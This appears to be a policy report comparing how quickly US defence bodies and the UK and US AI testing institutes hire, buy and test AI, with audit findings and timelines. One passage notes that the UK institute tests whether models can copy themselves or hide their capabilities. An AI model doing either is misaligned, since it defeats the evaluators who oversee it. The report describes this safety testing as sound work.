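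The federal government takes about 100 days on average to hire someone, according to the Office of Personnel Management, which in 2025 told agencies to get below 80. Staff who work with classified models or intelligence also need a security clearance. In 2024 and early 2025, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, although the 2004 law that created the Director of National Intelligence had set a goal of 60 days for most cases. Hiring and clearance partly overlap, because the background check can begin once a candidate has a conditional offer. Even so, a specialist from an AI company who has never held a clearance could easily wait most of a year before reading the files needed for the job. Borrowing cleared staff from another agency is much faster, but it leaves that agency with fewer people for its own work.

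The Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force in December 2025 to ease the shortage, aiming to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms. In early June 2026 the Tech Force had ten people on board. Most recruits may join in large groups, so a count on one date could make the scheme look slower than it is. Still, it had been running for nearly six months, longer than the average time to hire one person.

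Executive Order 14409, issued that same month, also called for expanding the Tech Force's routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists. The Congressional Research Service lists the deadline as 1 August. If the first specialists applied that day and hiring them took the average 100 days, they would start work in November, about five months after the order.

### A new body built to buy faster

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) comes closest to a direct test of whether a new body can avoid the Pentagon's purchasing delays. The Secretary of Defense created it in 2015, with an office in Silicon Valley, to bring commercial technology into the military quickly. AI and cybersecurity have been among its main fields, though its job is not specifically to respond to AI dangers.

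DIU changed the first steps of a purchase. It publishes a short description of a problem and gives companies around ten days to reply with no more than five pages or 15 slides. It invites the companies with the best replies to present their ideas, asks some of them for full proposals and negotiates agreements known as "other transactions". DIU's target was to sign within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal and to finish the prototype in another 12 to 24 months.

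GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) found that 85 per cent of awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023 exceeded the 90-day target, averaging about 172 days. DIU officials studied the causes and kept the target as an ideal that they did not expect to reach soon.

The clock also starts only after DIU has worked out what its military partner needs and whether a commercial market exists, a stage that has no target time. Adding the ten days for replies, the 172 days and the planned length of a prototype gives 18 to 30 months before anyone can sign a production contract. One project bought commercial data to help US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, follow malicious activity online. DIU signed agreements in 2021, and the companies finished their four prototypes by early 2023. Three of these had led to production awards by September 2024. A small underwater drone took longer. Its prototypes were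 complete in 2019, and the Navy awarded a production contract for one of them in 2023.

Prototypes can be useful before production begins. In a project that uses commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation, three of the four prototypes were already supplying information to military users. An AI security agency might likewise get a usable tool during a trial, if security approval allows real work at that stage.

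DIU made 450 prototype awards in those eight years, and 62 of them (14 per cent) led to production. However, many prototypes were unfinished and some projects had several competing ones. DIU prefers to count projects with at least one finished prototype, and 51 per cent of those reached production. Beck later put the cumulative rate at 56 per cent. DIU counts a project as a success when a government body signs a production or service contract, which may be well before the product is in wide use.

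The yearly totals have been less steady. Defense Daily reports that 10 products made the move in fiscal 2023, down from 17 the year before, although DIU made more awards than ever. Beck counted 13 in fiscal 2024. A prototype takes a year or two, so these figures mostly reflect awards from earlier years. Still, signing more first contracts does not necessarily lead to more products in use soon afterward.

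Part of the difficulty is money. DIU's partners in the military services provided more than 90 per cent of the funds for its prototypes, and a working prototype could stall because the partner had no long-term budget for it. Congress eased this in fiscal 2024 by adding about $589 million for fielding, which DIU had not requested. In Beck's best example of speed, DIU used $15 million of its new flexible money to help the Army buy small drones. He told Congress that this took six months from idea to first fielding, compared with an average of two to five years on the Pentagon's middle-tier acquisition pathway.

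That comparison sets a best case against an average. The starting point for the six months is also doubtful. According to Beck's own footnotes, the Army's requirement dates from June 2023 and the Army announced the chosen companies in September 2024, 15 months later, so the six months must leave out part of the wait. DIU may well have been faster than the Army would have been alone, but the testimony cannot show by how much.

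DIU could not establish it either. GAO found that three of the five performance goals DIU used until 2023, including the goal of getting products to troops, had no measurable target. DIU then adopted a new strategy aimed at the military's most critical needs. It promised measures for the strategy by February 2024 but still had none that September. DIU agreed with GAO's six recommendations, which were mostly about measuring results, but GAO still listed all six as open in August 2026.

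It is even harder to tell how quickly the Pentagon would have bought technology without DIU. Congress had allowed the Pentagon to use other transaction agreements for decades before DIU existed, so an ordinary contracting office could have copied the five-page application. But few of these offices had staff who knew the technology companies well. A military partner in the satellite navigation project told GAO that it would have struggled to choose a supplier without DIU's knowledge of the industry. DIU's wider reach may also slow it down, since by Beck's figures it received about 90 proposals for each request it published in fiscal 2024.

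DIU's greatest effect on speed may come through other offices. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to use DIU's purchasing method for software, and DIU has been training contracting staff from the military services. If they learn to use the method as well as DIU does, DIU will have sped up purchasing across a much larger budget than its own, and the case for keeping a separate buying office will be weaker.

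DIU's repeated changes of direction make it harder to compare its results from one year to the next. The Pentagon relaunched it in 2016, placed it under a research official in 2018 and moved it back under the Secretary in 2023. In July 2026 a new director replaced its seven technology priorities, which included AI and cyber, with three (Bennet, 2026, *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*).

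### Reforms since November 2025

In November 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to overhaul its whole purchasing system. Managers are to run related systems as a group so that they can move effort between projects. They are also to use designs whose parts can be replaced separately. The Pentagon was also considering a new way to combine existing commercial products into a working military system within 24 months of a request. Congress wrote related changes into that year's defence law.

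It is too early to judge the overhaul by the 12-year average for major weapons, because nearly all the programmes in GAO's 2026 assessment began under the old rules. GAO was wary of the overhaul because the department's development process remained slow and step-by-step after earlier reforms with the same aim. Most of the programmes it surveyed also reported problems with their purchasing workforce, and most had not replaced the staff they lost, so shorter procedures may save little time where the contracting officers who know them have left.

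The CIA announced its own purchasing framework on 9 February 2026, and its director promised "a radical shift towards a culture of speed, agility, and innovation". *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, welcomed the plan but gave no contract times from before or after the change. It said many start-ups had given up on intelligence contracts because the process was so slow. The author thought the real test would be whether the urgency lasted for years.

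President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing procedures for "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). By October they also had to agree on standard methods for testing AI systems and set up a partnership with AI companies to share information about threats. The Pentagon had three months to update its rules on autonomous weapons.

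These deadlines apply to procedures, so an agency that met the October date would have new rules for buying a model but would still need money, a contract and a security approval before anyone could use it. The memorandum could save a good deal of time on later purchases if agencies agree on one set of tests and accept each other's results. If each agency writes its own tests, a company would have to put a new model through several sets of them.

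Company clearances show the clearest measured gain so far. A firm needs a facility clearance before its staff can work with classified information, and start-ups often cannot learn what the military wants until they have one. Blake Moore, chief operating officer of the Pentagon's clearance agency, said in September 2026 that certain start-ups now got theirs in a fifth to a sixth of the previous time (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). Moore attributed this mainly to checking a firm's people, premises and equipment at the same time instead of one after another, and partly to automation.

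The agency gave no number of days or cases, and it had chosen these firms for special treatment, so other firms may still be waiting as long as before. But the explanation is plausible, since running reviews in parallel saves time without dropping any check. The improvement also came largely from an existing agency. DIU's contribution, the Bridge Program, will sponsor firms for clearances before they win a major contract. It took more than a year to plan and began in August 2026.

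### What the slow rules protect

Purchasing rules exist partly because governments have wasted money and favoured friends. Open competition gives an unknown company a chance against one whose executives know the minister. Security approval keeps attackers from getting into a network through a badly written program. An AI body may need this protection more than most agencies, because it holds secret test results and sometimes has access to unreleased models.

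Fast buying routes can reduce competition. DIU's prototype awards had cost about $1.7 billion by 2023, while the production contracts that followed could be worth more than $5.5 billion. If officials skip the second competition, a company that wins a small prototype contract can later receive a very large production contract without competing on price. That may be reasonable if the prototype worked and the need is urgent. It is riskier in AI, where a competitor may have released a better model by the time the prototype is finished.

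Fast procurement can go wrong, as it did with the Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System. The Army developed it on the rapid prototyping and fielding routes and produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs. GAO reported in June 2026 that these units would go into storage, apart from some that the Army might use for testing. The auditors blamed a habit of committing money quickly so that it can't be moved to other programmes. Testing a few dozen headsets properly first would have been faster in the end.

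The slow route doesn't guarantee value either, as the much more expensive GPS control system showed. Many delays also add no protection. A continuing resolution can hold up a project and raise its price without anyone checking it for waste or security flaws. Officials at a military base in San Antonio told GAO that a repair contract estimated at $579,000 had risen to $1,445,000 by the time a continuing resolution ended and they could sign it. Leaving an application unread for three months before a two-day check doesn't make it any safer.

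A new agency therefore has the most to gain from shortening queues and reusing other agencies' checks. It should be much more reluctant to drop trials with real users or the security review of software that will run on sensitive networks.

### How much a new body can change

A new body can set its own application forms and decide how many suppliers to consider, but others control most of the longest waits. Some of the durations below overlap, and they start from different points, so adding them up would overstate the total.

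| Stage | Typical duration | Fastest documented duration | Can a new body change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting new money through the budget | About 21 months after just missing a request | Median of 1 month for urgent military requests approved in 2010, using existing funds | No; Congress must provide money or flexibility |
| Waiting for a continuing resolution to end | About 123 days a year | None in fiscal 2019, when Congress passed the defence budget on time | No; needs Congress |
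| Delivering a major weapon | 11 to 12 years | 33 months from first request for the MRAP truck | Rarely; needs the services and usually Congress |
| Delivering equipment by the middle tier | 2 to 5 years | 6 months for Army drones, by DIU's count | Partly, if it has money and the technology is ready |
| Signing a prototype agreement | About 172 days at DIU | 90 days or less for 15 per cent of DIU's awards | Largely, once it has legal authority to use such agreements |
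| Moving from award to production | 12 to 24 months for the prototype, then no fixed time | Under 4 years for DIU's cyber threat data project | No; needs a partner with a budget |
| Getting authority to operate | No single official average | Reuse of another organisation's approval, with no published time | Partly; depends on the officials who own the network |
| Hiring | About 100 days | No comparable figure; the target is under 80 days | Partly; special hiring powers come from Congress or the personnel office |
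| Clearing a person for Top Secret | About 8 months | No comparable figure; the 2004 goal was 60 days | No; depends on the clearance agency |
| Clearing a company | No published average | A fifth to a sixth of the earlier time for selected start-ups | No; it can sponsor firms, but the clearance agency decides |

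## Audits and records of the Pentagon's AI offices

Since 2017 the Pentagon has assigned a series of offices to bring commercial AI into military use, and auditors have examined them repeatedly. The offices made some deliveries very quickly but took years to write some basic rules.

### Project Maven

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded Project Maven in a memo of 26 April 2017. It was set up to identify people, cars and other objects in video from military drones, which were recording far more than analysts could watch. The team started with six members and reported to the under secretary for intelligence. Congress funded the project within two months, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

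By early December, analysts were using Maven's first algorithms on missions against the Islamic State, a little over seven months after the memo. In an early account for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Allen (2017) counts about six months from when the money arrived and puts the cost at about $70 million.

None of Maven's six founders was an AI expert, so they began by finding experts in companies and universities. In a normal military purchase, one organisation writes the requirements, another develops the product and a third puts it into service, each waiting for the one before to finish. Maven did these jobs at the same time. Analysts began trying early versions of the software and reporting problems while people were still labelling the first 150,000 images.

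The team's problem also left some room for error. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow task that had plenty of data and put no lives at stake, and miscounting a car in a drone video does little harm. Allen wrote within weeks of the first delivery and reported praise from users, but no accuracy figures.

Maven fits the prediction that a new team helps most when no existing office knows how to do the work. According to Allen, nobody in the department had known how to buy and use this kind of AI. But the team relied on an older office, the Army Contracting Command, for its later contracts. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and a university agreement signed between September 2018 and February 2020, and found that officials had monitored them well. Maven's chief was the technical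 monitor for the contracts, so the person who needed the software also checked whether suppliers were delivering it.

But the team had not written down how it did this, and the inspector general warned that the methods could be lost as people left. Maven produced a written procedure and a purchasing guide before the report came out.

Making the work permanent took much longer. The Maven Smart System is the command and intelligence platform that grew out of the project. In spring 2026, more than eight years after the first algorithms went into use, Pentagon leaders ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Vincent reports that investment and use surged across the military that year.

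### The offices that followed

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in June 2018, was meant to do for the whole department what Maven had done for drone video. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), it began with several broad projects, including aircraft maintenance, disaster relief and soldiers' health. Its first product, software to predict engine faults in Black Hawk helicopters, reached a special operations unit for trials in about a year. Maven had been quicker, but it had only one product and did not have to coordinate other people's projects.

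CDAO took over the Joint Center and three other organisations in 2022. It inherited working products, so it is hard to tell how long its own start-up took. One of its main new products, a basic system for sharing battlefield information between the military services, was ready in February 2024, two years after the office opened.

| Body | Founding to first product in use | Scale at the start | Reported to | Heads |
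|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2017 | Just over 7 months | Six people; about $70 million | Under secretary for intelligence | Jack Shanahan, with Drew Cukor leading the team |
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018 | About a year, for trials | Coordinated AI projects above $15 million a year | Chief information officer at first | Jack Shanahan, Michael Groen |
| CDAO, 2022 | No clear date; 2 years to the battlefield information system | Four merged organisations | Deputy secretary, then from August 2025 the under secretary for research and engineering | Craig Martell, Radha Plumb, Douglas Matty, Cameron Stanley |
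| Super Intelligence Office, November 2026 | None; a change of name | The existing office | No change announced | Cameron Stanley |

Plumb led CDAO for about nine months and Matty for about eight. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Matty left in December 2025 to work on missile defence, a week after the office's biggest launch. Margie Palmieri, the deputy who had filled in between several permanent heads, had also announced her departure.

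People inside and outside the Pentagon disagreed about whether CDAO needed to report directly to the department's top leaders. The department gave it that direct line in 2021, then moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in August 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) called this a demotion that could put the president's AI plans at risk. Shanahan said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Senior officials had reportedly complained earlier that DIU's reporting to the same under secretary "impeded its influence".

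The Pentagon argued that the move would speed up delivery by putting research, engineering and use under one official. Four months later, CDAO launched a chatbot platform for the whole department, which is evidence against the prediction that the office's lower position would slow all its work. However, Michael strongly supported that project, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast the office handles work that interests him less.

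### What auditors found

Auditors have mostly examined how these offices set rules for the rest of the department. In June 2020 the inspector general reported that the Joint Center had adopted ethical principles for AI but still needed a process to count the department's AI projects accurately. The auditors also found weak passwords and other security lapses in a sample of military organisations and contractors that handled AI data.

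GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published that March, drew on the department's strategies, interviews with officials and a department-wide survey. It found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects was still incomplete. The inventory left out classified projects, and the department had no overall plan for finishing it. GAO closed its recommendation on this only after a 2023 White House order led the budget office to demand a plan for recording AI spending. The Pentagon had been building the inventory for years by then, so outside pressure may have achieved more than either AI office.

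Settling who was responsible for what took even longer. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that CDAO met its 1 June 2022 deadline for full operation, but its charter, due the same day, was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still gave responsibilities to the four organisations that had merged into CDAO, and the draft rules dealt with only six of those documents.

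Officials blamed the coordination needed across the department and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policies. CDAO and the chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant. CDAO was supposed to create it, but the chief information officer was in charge of information systems, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. They cooperated on other matters, and the chief information officer handed over two data policies in March 2024.

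CDAO issued its charter in November 2024, 29 months late. Nine months later the Pentagon moved the office and gave Michael three months to recommend changes to the charter, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In August 2026 officials told GAO that they were still coordinating those changes and a directive on everyone else's roles. They expected to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO asked for the roles to be defined.

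Guidance on buying AI was also delayed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) drew on interviews with defence officials and information from 13 companies that buy or build AI. One official said that setting up CDAO had paused work on department-wide guidance until the new office had a clear plan. The purchasing office had been working on such guidance in early 2022 but had issued none by December, and CDAO had no timetable for its own version.

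In December 2023, another GAO report called *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not identify which of its people worked on AI or which posts needed AI skills, although it had made AI expertise a priority in 2018. The Pentagon later promised to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it would need more money to do everything GAO had asked.

These three GAO reports made 14 recommendations, of which eight remained open in 2026. The department had closed six of the seven on strategy, inventory and roles, but none of the four on purchasing or the three on the workforce. GAO considered one workforce recommendation partly addressed.

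Open recommendations do not prove that troops got AI late. Military units bought AI without central guidance, and the Air Force wrote a guidebook with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Navy official told GAO that CDAO was helpful but the Navy did not depend on it. The inspector general dropped plans to examine CDAO's products and purchasing and evaluated only strategy and policy. CDAO objected that it was already carrying out its strategy without a traditional implementation plan. Still, without central guidance, each buyer has to solve the same problems again. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the Pentagon, did not regularly collect lessons from buying AI.

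### GenAI.mil

CDAO's fastest success is GenAI.mil, which lets defence staff use commercial chatbots for sensitive but unclassified work. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Almost two months later, it had more than a million users, and five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

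In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026)). Eleven days later CDAO (2026) announced that more than 1.6 million people "have used" the platform. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform used it daily, so Michael was probably quoting the number who had used it at least once. CDAO has also reported nearly 40 million prompts from the first million users, about 40 each. If the platform took about two months to reach a million users, that is less than one prompt per person a day.

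Even so, the launch was very quick for a department of about 3.5 million people. Michael explained that the old rules had been unclear and "we just blew through that". The software already existed, and many staff had learned to use it at home. As with the MRAP truck, officials provided authority and money for a finished product. The delay looks longer to users, because the public had had ChatGPT for three years before most defence staff had a similar tool at work.

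The usage figures do not show how well the tool works. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take five hours instead of 200, and CDAO says many tasks now take days instead of months, but neither published a measurement. TNW's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* points out that the Pentagon has not disclosed error rates. If someone has to check every reference in a drafted report, the tool saves less time.

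### The targets of January 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set out seven "pace-setting" projects. CDAO says one of them, Swarm Forge, took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. The office does not say how many drones or operators were involved, or how long the military had wanted these capabilities. Another project, Agent Network, aims to deploy its first AI agents for targeting within a year, so its deadline has not passed.

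The strategy also requires suppliers to provide their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to the blog Konrad Defense. This is a good target because outsiders can look up the release date, but to check compliance they would also need the Pentagon to publish the day each model became available to its staff. Public accounts disagree on when the second and third suppliers joined. Konrad Defense says ChatGPT and Grok were on GenAI.mil within weeks of its launch, but in late April DefenseScoop (2026) still described them as planned.

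### Replicator

Replicator's progress is easier to check because its target had a number and a date. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the programme would give the military several thousand cheap drones and other autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The existing Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) ran it, so the Pentagon did not have to create an agency first. The first systems reached troops in May 2024, nine months after the announcement, but by the August 2025 deadline the military had received only hundreds, according to press reports.

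Replicator was still fast by the standards of weapons programmes. It had strong support from the deputy secretary, an experienced buying office and a product it could count, much like the MRAP task force. But MRAP had far more money, and Replicator needed several kinds of drone that could work together. The final stage was easier for Maven and GenAI.mil because software costs little to copy, whereas each extra drone has to be built.

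In 2025 the Pentagon passed Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In October 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth proposed another new organisation, an Autonomous Warfare Command. DIU's director, Owen West, took a leave of absence to help set it up (Vincent, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, 2026), about three months after he had reset DIU's own priorities. Two months after the proposal, the leaders of the effort were still setting deadlines to firm up the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

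### What reorganisation interrupted

The purchasing guidance and the charter are the clearest cases of reorganisation itself causing delay. An official linked the pause in the guidance directly to CDAO's creation, and the move in 2025 reopened a newly issued charter. In both cases officials stopped to wait for a new office or a new boss. The statistical studies of repeated reform provide only indirect evidence of such delays.

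Work on Advana, the Pentagon's shared data platform, was also interrupted, for several reasons. Advana began as an accounting tool in 2021, and by 2023 its more than 72,000 users were straining the system. In June 2024 CDAO paused development to rebuild it, and a month later announced a ten-year contract worth up to $15 billion to bring in more suppliers. CDAO then lost two of the platform's top architects and nearly 60 per cent of its workers in the Trump administration's staff cuts, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). The Pentagon put the contract on hold in July 2025.

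CDAO moved to its new parent organization in August, so the move cannot have caused those earlier delays. A Pentagon official rejected "claims of dysfunction", and some staff hoped the move would restore the lost posts. Meanwhile, some units had gone back to exchanging data by phone and email, which could take days or weeks, whereas Advana had provided answers immediately.

Staff had begun leaving well before the move. By spring 2025, CDAO had lost its head of mission analytics, the head of a major series of command-and-control experiments, its acting head of acquisition and assurance, and the director of the Defense Digital Service along with her team, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. Some left through the government's resignation scheme and others by choice. CDAO later closed its chief technology officer's directorate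 and said the closure had "minimal mission impact".

Some of the work that stopped may not have been worth continuing. The Joint Center had started the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI. CDAO merged parts of it into Advana and later ended support for it, telling GAO that people across the department had adopted alternatives. If they had, the merger removed a duplicate, although the department still lost the months it spent building and moving the old platform.

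These changes disrupted contracts less than policies. Booz Allen Hamilton, the main contractor for Advana, remained under contract into early 2027 despite the pause, the staff cuts and the move. A contractor can keep working under a signed contract while officials argue about a charter, but it still needs someone in government to make decisions.

After the Pentagon renamed CDAO in November 2026, some senior posts were reportedly empty. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director of the Maven Smart System had left, less than four months after the Pentagon announced her appointment. Those vacancies could slow decisions more than the renaming does.

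### Using AI and responding to its dangers

CDAO's stated mission is to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The successes above show how quickly a defence office can fund, buy and introduce AI when the technology is ready and the office's leaders care about it. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly officials would notice a dangerous capability in a company's unreleased model, or get a hospital to install a patch.

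Some of CDAO's work is closer to responding to danger. Its founding instructions included sending digital specialists to help in crises. It also published a voluntary toolkit for checking that AI projects are reliable and properly controlled, and in early 2025 it had a unit for AI assurance. These safeguards protect soldiers and civilians from the military's own AI, but the office has no general responsibility for dangerous models outside the military.

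Fast adoption can also create work for the people responsible for safety. By June 2026 about 50,000 people had signed up for generative AI training, roughly one for every 30 users Michael claimed, and the training had a waiting list.

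## The record of the AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each assigned a civilian body to check AI companies' new models for dangers. Britain announced a taskforce on 24 April 2023, with £100 million, according to Computer Weekly, and it later became the UK AI Security Institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute, now CAISI, about six months later, on 1 November 2023.

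The British and American bodies are unusually easy to compare because they had much the same task and dealt with many of the same companies. The British taskforce's chair reported jointly to the prime minister and to the minister in charge of its department. The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a long-established Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The American case is therefore a rough guide to what might have happened in Britain if ministers had given the job to an older agency.

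### About thirteen months to a first published test

| Milestone | UK institute, days from April 2023 announcement | CAISI, days from November 2023 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| First head named | 55 (18 June 2023) | 98 (7 February 2024) |
| Developers agree to give access | 49 (12 June 2023) | 302 (29 August 2024) |
| Testing before release has begun | 287 at most (5 February 2024) | 356 at most (22 October 2024) |
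| First published test | 392 (20 May 2024) | 384 (19 November 2024) |

The British and American institutes took almost exactly the same time to go from announcement to first published results. Britain published six months earlier, but it had also started six months earlier.

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Eleven weeks later the research team had more than 50 years of such experience combined, and by the end of October it had 150 (Hogarth, 2023). Total years of experience is an odd measure, because one veteran counts for more than several bright graduates. The total rose only to 168 by January, when the institute had 23 technical researchers.

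Promises of access came much faster than tests. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would open their models to British researchers, a few days before the government named Hogarth as chair. Eight months later, Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that testing before release had begun. The first results the institute published came from April 2024 tests of models that were already public, which it did not name. By then it had also tested at least one model before release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), but it did not publish those results.

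In the United States the order was reversed. CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been in the job for more than six months when Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024. Less than eight weeks later, CAISI had tested a new Anthropic model before its release.

The near tie overstates CAISI's own performance, because CAISI carried out its first published test jointly with the British institute. The two had agreed in April 2024 to make their testing methods compatible, so the Americans could learn from a team that had spent its first year working out what an AI testing institute should do. On the other hand, the test was of an unreleased model, which takes more cooperation from the developer than testing a public one.

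### The two institutes year by year

Since 2024 the two institutes have moved apart, mostly in size and stability.

| Year | UK institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million at the start; Ollie Ilott as director; three names in seven months | Announced in November, with no director |
| 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers by May; 16 models tested by November | Kelly director from February; first two agreements; two joint tests published |
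| 2025 | Renamed AI Security Institute in February; Adam Beaumont becomes director; over 30 models tested in total | Kelly leaves in February; renamed CAISI in June; test of Chinese models published in September |
| 2026 | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff; Henry de Zoete as director; moved to the Prime Minister's office | $10 million a year; two directors leave between April and July; three more agreements; renamed CAISSI |

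The British institute reported testing 16 models in its first year, and Beaumont (2025) gave a running total of more than 30 in *Our 2025 year in review*. That suggests about 15 more in the following 13 months, a slightly slower monthly rate, although the actual total may be higher. The institute was growing quickly over the same period, but the extra staff seem to have gone into more demanding tests, such as whether a model can copy itself or hide what it can do, rather than into testing many more models.

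A similar count would be unfair to CAISI, which did not publish all its tests, but the published ones give a rough measure of speed. The AI Security Institute and CAISI released joint results on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 days after the model's release, and on OpenAI's o1 after 13 days. CAISI took longer to report on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its first report came out on 30 September 2025, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). That was about 40 days after the release of the newest model it covered and 253 days after the release of the oldest, R1, which had caused alarm in Washington that January.

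DeepSeek gave CAISI no early access, so CAISI could not start testing until public release. Publication dates also overstate the delay in the two joint tests, because the developers heard the findings before release. The private briefing matters more than the publication to an official who has to make a decision, but neither institute routinely discloses when its briefings take place.

### CAISI's year without a permanent head

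By late 2026 CAISI was struggling. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director. It had stopped publishing its research, reportedly on White House orders.

In April, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly out after four days as director (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. Fall gave no public reason for leaving (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026).

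CAISI seems to have kept up its pace despite all this. On 1 May 2026 it published a test of another DeepSeek model. Four days later it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older ones. Specialists can evidently keep testing for some time while their superiors change. A vacancy probably does more harm when the office needs someone to argue for a budget or stand up to a rival agency.

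Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The British record partly supports the second view, since the UK institute has had a line to the prime minister and good funding from the start. But the British chair's reporting line was official and published and came with £100 million, whereas CAISI's is informal and its budget was still $10 million in November. If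 CAISI's senior people leave for the White House and nobody replaces them, the government may make faster decisions based on worse tests.

Congress could strengthen CAISI without moving it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make it harder for a president to close the centre, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

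### Why Britain pulled ahead

Supporters of the British institute often credit its beginnings as a "start-up inside government" with direct access to the prime minister. That access clearly helped early on. Three leading companies promised to open their models within seven weeks of the taskforce's announcement, whereas CAISI waited ten months for signed agreements. Sunak released Ilott, a senior official in his private office, to run the taskforce, and Downing Street's data science team helped it get computing power. Sunak was also hosting an international AI safety summit that November, which gave everyone a deadline.

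But Britain took at least as many days as the United States to reach a published test, which suggests that access to the prime minister was not decisive. The promises of access came before the taskforce had staff to use them. Of the six stages, Sunak's backing saved time on getting access and finding staff, but the taskforce then had to spend months inventing its tests.

Exemptions from pay and purchasing rules explain less of the taskforce's speed than its start-up image suggests. Its first progress report said that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", with the Treasury controlling its spending as it would any department's. Hogarth wrote in 2024 that he would leave readers to guess how much bureaucracy the team had overcome, which suggests that the team was not exempt from it.

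Pay was somewhat more flexible. In its 2025 job advertisements, the institute put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, including a special allowance for technical skills. The top of that range was roughly $190,000, close to the ceiling on ordinary federal salaries in the United States that year. Britain therefore could not offer its specialists much more cash than CAISI could, but it had the advantage of recruiting in London, where AI companies generally pay less than in San Francisco. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector.

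Continuity of personnel is a better explanation. The British body had four names in its first 22 months, but testing continued throughout. It has also had three directors, but Hogarth has been chair since June 2023, under three prime ministers from two parties. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, has been there since the beginning. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A company that had dealt with the institute in 2023 could still find familiar people there three years later.

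The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 put that continuity at risk, because the institute had to move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that any such organisation would need 12 months to get going, the equivalent of three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). His estimate is half the two years White and Dunleavy found for whole departments. But the institute moved as a unit, so the change may have had little effect on most of its testers. Ilott also returned, to lead a new AI Taskforce in the same office (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

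Money probably explains most of the difference in size. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computers worth over £1.5 billion. CAISI could not pay for a team like that on $10 million. The extra money did not get Britain to its first published test any sooner, but it seems to have paid for more testing and more thorough testing.

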